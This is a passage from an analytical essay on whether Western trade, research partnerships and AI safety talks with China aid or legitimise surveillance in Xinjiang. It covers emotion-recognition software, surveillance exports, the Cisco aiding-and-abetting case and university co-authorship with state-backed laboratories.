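Enforcement weakened in 2025, when customs detained US$178 million worth of goods, down 87 percent from 2024, according to The Wire China. Former officials and members of Congress suspected that the Trump administration had moved customs staff to tariff work or wanted to avoid friction with Beijing before a summit. A trade lawyer suggested instead that importers had become better at avoiding suspect goods. Better compliance may explain part of the fall, but it usually happens gradually, and detentions dropped abruptly after new tariffs took effect in April. In July customs stopped only 14 shipments, according to CSIS.

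The current figures are hard to compare with the old ones because the customs agency began counting each stopped item separately in January 2026. This produced a total of more than 39,000 "shipments" for 2025, three times the 2024 figure. A spokesperson said the agency continued to prioritize enforcement.

The August additions to the blacklist were the first since President Trump returned to office. In October 2026 the government added the Chinese genetics company BGI Group and two affiliates, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech, bringing the total to 190. According to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026), officials determined that the three companies help the Xinjiang government build and run mass surveillance using genetic data.

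Officials thus used a forced-labour law against three companies they accused of aiding surveillance. They also said all three met the law's test for taking part in labour transfers, but the evidence they described publicly concerned genetic testing. BGI told the Associated Press that it "has not engaged in any form of forced labor" (Tang, 2026, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*). China's commerce ministry said there is no forced labour in China (Ma, 2026, *China opposes US blacklisting of three Chinese firms*, a state media report). The EU will apply its own ban on products of forced labour from December 2027.

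### Software that claims to read feelings

Companies sell emotion recognition as a way to spot dangerous travellers, lying suspects and bored pupils. Article 19's *Emotional Entanglement* (2021) covers 27 companies working on the technology. Eight were chosen from 19 firms tagged in a Chinese company directory, and the other 19 appeared in articles about those eight. The report draws on academic papers, news reports and marketing material in Chinese, but not on product tests. It is a good guide to what companies promised and which institutions tried the technology, but not to how widely anyone used it. It also notes that some of the companies might already have closed.

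Ten of the companies sold to the police or other security bodies. One of them, Xinktech, reportedly supplied an interrogation system to police and prosecutors in several regions, including Xinjiang. Another, Alpha Hawkeye, had equipment at a railway station in the eastern city of Yiwu, where a local news story credited it with catching 153 "criminals" in a year. The offence in the headline was carrying two identity cards, which an ordinary document check can reveal. Readers also cannot judge the system's accuracy from the story without knowing how many innocent people it flagged.

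In schools, Hanwang Education's system scored pupils on their behaviour. It rated one pupil as focused for 94 percent of his English lessons but marked down his participation because he had answered only one question in a week. Taipei Times (2021) reported that Lenovo sold education technology that included emotion recognition, but that Article 19's researchers could not tell how many schools had switched it on. Carmakers used similar software to detect tired or angry drivers. A Great Wall Motors car played more up-tempo music after it classified a reporter as angry.

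Most of these products rely on a theory that the American psychologist Paul Ekman began developing in the 1960s. It holds that people everywhere show the same few emotions with the same facial expressions, and that fleeting "micro-expressions" reveal feelings they try to hide. Article 19 cited a review of about 1,000 papers which concluded that attempts to read feelings from faces alone are "at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity". Other researchers found that six basic emotions were, on average, only weakly associated with their supposed expressions.

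Some companies responded to such doubts by adding voice, posture or heart rate. This gives the software more to measure, but an interrogator cannot tell from a racing heart whether a suspect is guilty or just frightened. A startup called Miaodong claimed that its accuracy rose from 50 to 80 percent after police shared interrogation videos with it. If the police also decided which people in the videos had been lying, the software may only have learned to reproduce their judgments. The scientific objection is weaker for detecting driver fatigue, which has visible signs such as yawning and blinking.

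Better software could in principle answer the scientific objection to emotion recognition, but Article 19's rights objection would remain and might become more serious. A machine that could read feelings would expose what people had chosen not to express, and staying silent would no longer protect a suspect. Pupils, prisoners and passengers usually cannot opt out. Article 19 therefore called for the technology's design, development, deployment, sale and transfer to be banned before its use became widespread.

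Companies reply that the technology can save lives. Taipei Times reported that a representative of Taigusys, which sells to prisons and schools, cited a security guard who stabbed 41 people in southern China in June 2020 and said technology could have prevented the attack. This assumes that the guard's face would have shown beforehand that he was dangerous, which the scientists dispute. Still, a ban on design is much broader than a ban on police use, since it would also stop research into whether any of these systems work.

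The study describes Western institutions as both partners and precedents. In 2018 NuraLogix, a Canadian company that infers emotion from blood flow in the face, agreed to develop "emotional AI" with Joyware, a Chinese surveillance firm. Chinese police academies and companies also cited an American airport programme, which trained officers to look for suspicious expressions, as proof that emotion recognition worked. They left out the criticism that the programme was unscientific and encouraged racial profiling. This is fairly direct evidence that the programme helped legitimise emotion recognition in China, although it did so without any American dealings with China.

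### What the EU has banned

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes part of the ban Article 19 wanted. Since February 2025 it has prohibited the sale and use of AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Hanwang's classroom scores would be illegal. The Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion, so a drowsiness alarm in a lorry remains lawful.

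The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition does not cover police interrogations or border checks, where a wrong reading can do the most harm. The Act classes these uses as "high-risk" and regulates them. The ban also does not stop a European company from selling such a system to police abroad. Data protection law offers only partial protection. Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* points out that information about emotions does not always count as personal data.

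Article 19's survey, now almost six years old, is still good evidence that Chinese police and schools experimented with emotion recognition, but it cannot show how many of them use it in 2026.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance

Article 19 found that none of the Chinese companies it studied appeared to have immediate plans to export emotion recognition. Other kinds of Chinese surveillance technology were already selling well abroad. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018*, subtitled *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, assessed 65 countries. The Internet Society, which co-sponsored the report, wrote in *Internet Freedom Declines Again, with 'Polarized Echo Chambers' Aiding Censorship Efforts* that since January 2017, 36 of these countries had sent representatives to Chinese training programmes on censorship and surveillance, and 18 had bought monitoring technology or face-recognition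 systems from Chinese companies.

Freedom House concluded that China was exporting a model of government as well as equipment. The figures support the claim about equipment better than the claim about government, because an official can attend a seminar without copying what it teaches, and a democracy can buy the same camera as a dictatorship. DW reported that Germany was among the governments that had bought Chinese telecoms or surveillance equipment. China's foreign ministry dismissed the findings as "without basis". As a remedy, Freedom House proposed that democracies show they could deal with disinformation and cyberattacks without restricting rights, which is quite different from cutting ties with China.

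Sheena Greitens argued in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) that many governments buy Chinese systems to reduce crime and disorder at home. Persuading China to stop selling would therefore leave the demand in place. Police can still turn a camera network bought to catch thieves against protesters.

Other suppliers could meet some of that demand. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Steven Feldstein, 2019) found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. Israel is a more important supplier than China of spyware, which gives police access to a target's phone. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Brian Kot, 2023) identified 74 governments that had bought spyware or phone-forensics tools from private companies, 56 of them from firms based in Israel or connected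 to it.

Internet freedom has continued to decline since Freedom House published its warning. The 2018 edition of its survey recorded the eighth consecutive year of global decline, and the 2025 edition recorded the fifteenth. The scores measure obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights, regardless of who supplied the technology. The decline is consistent with the spread of Chinese methods, but the scores would be much the same if governments had become more repressive using American cameras, Israeli spyware and their own laws.

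## Whether cooperation aids or legitimizes surveillance

In its 2019 report on the police app, Human Rights Watch asked foreign governments to impose targeted sanctions on officials responsible for abuses in Xinjiang and to control exports of technology used in the abuses. It also asked that state-run universities avoid the Xinjiang police and the companies implicated.

The other organizations also asked for limited measures, none of which amounts to a boycott of Chinese institutions. Article 19 proposed banning one technology, ASPI wanted brands to try audits and remedies before leaving a factory, and Freedom House's proposal was about how democracies behave at home. IPVM published evidence about products and suppliers for buyers and governments to act on.

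The advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) has since argued more broadly that Western "digital components, hardware, and know-how" enabled the repression of Uyghurs. Its examples range from microchips and cloud computing to research partnerships and "talent pathways".

### The material-support argument

Written out in full, the claim that engagement gives material support to surveillance has four premises:

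1. Chinese security bodies use certain goods, money or knowledge to commit abuses.
2. A Western institution helps to supply them.
3. The supply makes a difference, because the security bodies could not easily have got the same thing elsewhere.
4. The institution knows this, or would find out if it checked.

If all four are true, the institution is contributing to abuse and should stop. Critics usually focus on the first two. The third is often the hardest to prove, although engineers who worked on Xinjiang's police systems said foreign software was irreplaceable at the time.

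The consultancy Strategy Risks applied the argument to universities in "Shared Labs, Shared Harm" (December 2025). The Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that campaigns against dictatorships, paid for the research. The research covers two state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). The two laboratories published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors, according to *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), an article from NTD, a broadcaster founded by Falun Gong practitioners.

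Both laboratories have ties to CETC, the state contractor behind the IJOP. SAIRI's director since 2020, Lu Jun, is a senior scientist from CETC, and Zhejiang Lab counts CETC among its partners. SAIRI also works with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and in 2024 it signed contracts with iFlytek and SenseTime, two companies under US sanctions over Xinjiang.

The evidence on what the joint papers contributed is much weaker. The figure of 3,000 counts every paper with an overseas co-author, including work on medical imaging and optics. Strategy Risks said the risk came from the laboratories' ties to the security state, "not from the scientific framing of the projects themselves". The accusation also varies in strength. Fox News quoted a Strategy Risks press release as saying that the collaborations "facilitated human rights abuses", while the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored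 Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) says that they "risk enabling" them. The evidence supports only the weaker wording, because a partner's connections show only where knowledge could have gone.

SAIRI's papers acknowledge the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. Across all the papers that Strategy Risks studied, the National Science Foundation appears 106 times, according to The Spectator's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025). An acknowledgement usually means that a grant paid for some of the Western author's work. Chinese laboratories rarely receive the grants directly and benefit through co-authorship, according to Strategy Risks, which the Human Rights Foundation quotes in its press release. The claim in a heading of the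 same release that American funding "reached Chinese surveillance partners" therefore needs to be read with care.

### A tracker built for mice

One of the named projects is AlphaTracker, which tracked laboratory mice. The press release describes it as combining "pose estimation, multi-object tracking, and identity recognition" and as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". *AlphaTracker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the software as a tool for neuroscientists who study social behaviour and need to tell near-identical animals apart. The software was tested on two mice in a cage and four in a metal chamber, and it sorted their behaviour into categories such as digging, face grooming and chasing.

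The software finds each mouse in a video frame and marks its snout, ears and the base of its tail. It then finds the mouse in the next frame whose position overlaps most with the first, and gives both the same number. "Identity" here means that a mouse keeps its number until the end of the video. The software matches by position, so it cannot recognize a particular person's face or gait.

AlphaTracker is a poor example of American know-how reaching the Chinese police, because the Chinese side already had a program for tracking human bodies. Chen and colleagues adapted AlphaTracker from that program, AlphaPose, which two of the Shanghai authors had helped to write years earlier. AlphaTracker still has some relevance to surveillance, since they suggested that their method for classifying behaviour could, with training, work on marmosets, fish and humans.

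QDTrack is a better example. Pang, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking*, trained software to follow many objects through a video by their appearance. It learns by comparing hundreds of regions in pairs of images until it can match views of the same object and tell different objects apart. A police force could plausibly want such tracking. A later version by Fischer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *QDTrack*, lists "safety monitoring", video analytics and self-driving cars among the uses of this kind of tracking.

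SAIRI's involvement in either tool is less clear. NTD's summary of the Strategy Risks report attributes both to SAIRI, but the papers list other affiliations. AlphaTracker's include Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which has a similar name to SAIRI but is a separate institution. QDTrack's Chinese affiliation is Zhejiang University in 2020 and the Shanghai laboratory in 2022. Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded SAIRI, so SAIRI may be indirectly linked to AlphaTracker. Strategy Risks may also have confused SAIRI with the laboratory.

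### What joint work adds to open publication

The AlphaTracker and QDTrack teams put their code online, so a Chinese police laboratory could download either tool without knowing any of the authors. Chinese officials do read foreign research. A 2025 Chinese report on AI safety, co-written by someone affiliated with the Ministry of Public Security, cites work by a German cybersecurity centre, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Ending joint work would not prevent this kind of access if researchers kept publishing.

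Joint work can still give a partner more than it could get from published research. Co-authors learn which approaches failed and how to get an unreliable system working, and students take those skills to their next jobs. A partner may also supply data that is never published, such as the DNA samples from Yale, and some results would not exist without both teams. Critics would therefore need to identify what the Chinese partner received beyond the published paper.

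Formal partnerships are more promising to examine than lists of co-authors, because they involve people and money over several years. The University of Bath named Zhejiang Lab as an international partner in CAMERA 2.0, a programme with $13 million of British public funding that the Human Rights Foundation says focused on gait recognition. In October 2026 Strategy Risks published a report on the University of Wisconsin, which set up a joint research institute with China's Southeast University in 2017. Kredo (2026), in *University of Wisconsin Researchers ‘Helped China Tighten Its Surveillance Machine’*, reported that the findings also include joint research with a sanctioned defence conglomerate and participation in a radio-astronomy project in Xinjiang. The astronomy project may raise questions about sanctions, but radio astronomy is not surveillance of people.

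### How universities defend their ties

The universities named in "Shared Labs, Shared Harm" have offered little direct defence. NTD reported that they had not responded by publication, and Fox News asked MIT, Harvard and Princeton for comment but printed no reply. The case for research ties has to come from what academics have written elsewhere.

Lester, Tsai and colleagues (2023) describe MIT's approach in the journal Science. Since 2019 the university has reviewed proposed formal engagements with China case by case for risks to national security, human rights and economic competitiveness. It has approved many, rejected some and attached conditions to others. Reviewers must also consider the risk of saying no, because American science depends heavily on Chinese talent. In 2019, more of the foreign students earning science and engineering doctorates in the United States came from China than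 from the next nine countries combined, and most Chinese doctoral graduates stay.

MIT also has fixed limits. Its staff should not collaborate with Chinese military research institutes, or form relationships with companies or other bodies if there is "credible evidence" that they contribute to the suppression of human rights in China. This resembles what Human Rights Watch asked for in 2019. SAIRI's work with the police ministry looks like a reason to apply the human-rights rule. But Lester and colleagues did not identify the projects that MIT rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule has ever stopped one. They also conceded that lead researchers usually don't know enough about a partner's links to the Chinese state, or where to find out.

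Others object to counting papers. COGR, an association of American research universities, relayed concerns that co-authorship alone does not show how deep a collaboration was, or even that a meaningful one existed. Printed affiliations may also be out of date. These concerns were about a different report, on defence laboratories, but they apply equally to the 3,000 papers.

Over 700 academics signed a letter against the SAFE Research Act, a bill that would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with Chinese military and intelligence bodies. The House of Representatives passed the bill in November 2025. Steven Kivelson, the Stanford physicist who organized the letter, said that his own work on quantum matter relied on Chinese expertise and had no military use in the near future. That is a good reason not to restrict quantum physics, but it does not apply to computer science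 research on tracking crowds.

Political pressure has grown since then. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities, including Harvard and MIT, to audit their research ties with China, according to The Star's *Harvard, MIT among 30 US universities ordered to audit China research ties* (2026). A higher-education group complained that the Pentagon had implied wrongdoing without presenting evidence.

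### Cisco and the legal test for aiding abuse

American courts spent 15 years on a case that directly raised the question of material support. In 2011 practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the American networking company Cisco over the Golden Shield, an internet surveillance system. They alleged that Cisco had designed it for the Chinese authorities, who used it to find, arrest and torture believers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, they also alleged that Cisco had marketed its services as useful for the crackdown and had called Falun Gong an "evil cult" in internal materials. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*, Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it doesn't customize products for repression.

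A trial court dismissed the suit in 2014. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived much of it, using a test from international law. Under that test, to aid and abet a crime, a company must give help that has a substantial effect on the crime and know that it is helping, but it does not have to want the crime to happen.

The test distinguishes between cases that are all called "complicity." A company that builds a system for the police to hunt members of a religious group, knowing that the police torture them, would meet both parts of the test. The AlphaTracker team would meet neither on the known facts. A company that sells ordinary hardware through a distributor might have helped, but a court would have to determine how much the hardware mattered and what the company knew.

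No court will now apply this test to Cisco's conduct under the two laws the plaintiffs relied on. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six of the nine justices in the US Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on 23 June 2026. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law. Barrett held that it does not allow judges to create new rights to sue, because that power belongs to Congress and such suits interfere with foreign policy. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Barrett read that word as requiring a causal connection between torturer and victim, which excludes people who merely assist.

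The US Supreme Court did not decide whether Cisco had helped the Chinese police, so neither the ruling nor the lawsuit establishes Cisco's guilt or innocence. CFR's *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, whose author had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, noted that the justices could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence. Congress could still pass a law allowing lawsuits for aiding such abuses. Until it does, the main constraints on American companies are export controls, sanctions and voluntary standards such as the UN Guiding Principles.

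### Legitimation

The legitimation argument starts from the idea that people infer from a partnership that each side finds the other acceptable. A body tied to the police can use that inference to recruit staff, win contracts or deflect criticism. Much of "Shared Labs, Shared Harm" makes more sense as a version of this argument. The paper mainly objects to the "shocking normalization" of security-linked laboratories as ordinary research partners, and stresses that the problem is not covert espionage.

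Megvii, the face-recognition company in the Huawei test, named as a member of its ethics committee a man who said he had never joined. Megvii evidently thought his name would make it look more respectable, but the episode does not show that the list impressed any customer or regulator. It also complicates the argument for staying away from such companies, since he seems to have done so and Megvii used his name anyway.

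Strategy Risks also looked for public criticism of China by about 30 AI ethics centres. Only two, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation told Fox News that financial ties often keep such centres quiet. That may be true of some, but a count of statements doesn't show why the others were silent. Many centres rarely condemn any government, and the published figures include no comparison with their statements about surveillance elsewhere. The finding is fair evidence that the centres neglected Chinese abuses, but weaker evidence that they helped legitimize them.

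### What Beijing means by AI safety

ASPI's *The party's AI* (December 2025), produced with the Human Rights Foundation, extends the debate to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, published on ASPI's own site, The Strategist, summarizes the main findings. AI now carries out much of the online censorship in China, and Chinese models censor politically sensitive images as well as text. The government funds models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan explicitly to monitor what people say online, in China and abroad.

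The researchers also found AI in use at each stage of criminal justice. Police use it to identify suspects, courts use it to help draft indictments, and some prisons use it to monitor inmates' expressions and emotions. Article 19 had warned about that last use in 2021.

ASPI claims that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety "prioritises regime security above human wellbeing". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can use it for preventing a chatbot from criticizing the party as well as for preventing one from helping to make a weapon. Supporters of engagement accept part of this. Lawfare, an American national-security publication, described China's existing AI rules as strict but focused on protecting censorship and information control. But ASPI's claim is about priorities, and Chinese specialists do work on other dangers. For example,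 the German research that the 2025 Chinese report cited was about "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards.

In The Strategist, ASPI recommends that democracies refuse to buy opaque or politically filtered models, make companies disclose hidden filters, restrict exports of surveillance technology and require human rights due diligence throughout AI supply chains. These recommendations do not include avoiding talks with China about AI safety.

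In their investigations published between 2018 and 2021, the five organizations also did not claim that such talks legitimize surveillance. They were writing before the first international AI safety summit, which took place in 2023. Opponents of the talks draw that conclusion themselves from the evidence of abuse and the idea that a meeting confers respectability.

### Talks on shared dangers

Supporters reply that talks can be narrow enough to avoid either aiding or legitimizing surveillance. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked which kinds of joint research would spread dangerous capabilities or sensitive information. They concluded that shared safety protocols and methods for verifying what others are doing with AI may be suitable for cooperation. Methods for checking that a rival has kept an agreement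 are of little use to police looking for Uyghurs. On this view, diplomats can discuss an accident that could hurt both countries without approving of the camps, just as arms-control negotiators can work together without approving of each other's prisons.

Governments can also hold talks with China while keeping up pressure on it. A Lawfare article recommended both engaging Beijing to shape its future rules on models that can be used for hacking and tightening controls on chips. A government that followed this advice would restrict the hardware that surveillance needs while discussing a danger that both sides want to reduce.

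Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on AI safety research, shows why critics remain uneasy. The people it lists include some from Huawei, which tested a Uyghur alarm in 2018, as well as from ByteDance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Meta and ControlAI, a Western campaign group. The material-support argument is weak here, because Huawei could read about any technology in the published document anyway. But a reader who knows Huawei only from that list would take it for a company like the others.

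Choosing partners creates the same difficulty. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a paper written for government AI safety institutes, recommends the Shanghai AI Laboratory as a counterpart for technical research. The laboratory is named on the AlphaTracker paper and the later QDTrack paper. *Profile*, by the German think tank MERICS, describes it as driving both AI safety and AI development, so a Western institute cannot easily meet its safety researchers without also dealing with people who build the technology.

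Critics can also point to Beijing's motives. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government's support for its new AI safety body, CnAISDA, "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". If so, inviting China to international AI safety forums is itself a concession, because participation is what Beijing wants. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues) lists "international signaling on AI safety" as part of China's AI strategy, alongside helping its technology companies expand abroad.

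This rejoinder is stronger than the claim that talks leak technology, but a wish to take part can coexist with real concern about the risks. The Carnegie Endowment also called the creation of CnAISDA a significant victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic dangers from AI, and refusing to meet them could weaken them at home. That wish is also not evidence that the talks have made surveillance more acceptable to anyone.

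Organizers can reduce the risk by naming the danger under discussion, such as AI-assisted hacking, instead of signing statements about "AI safety" that Beijing can read as support for censorship. They can also decline to invite the Ministry of Public Security and its suppliers, including Huawei. These precautions would not satisfy a critic who thinks any invitation makes China more respectable.
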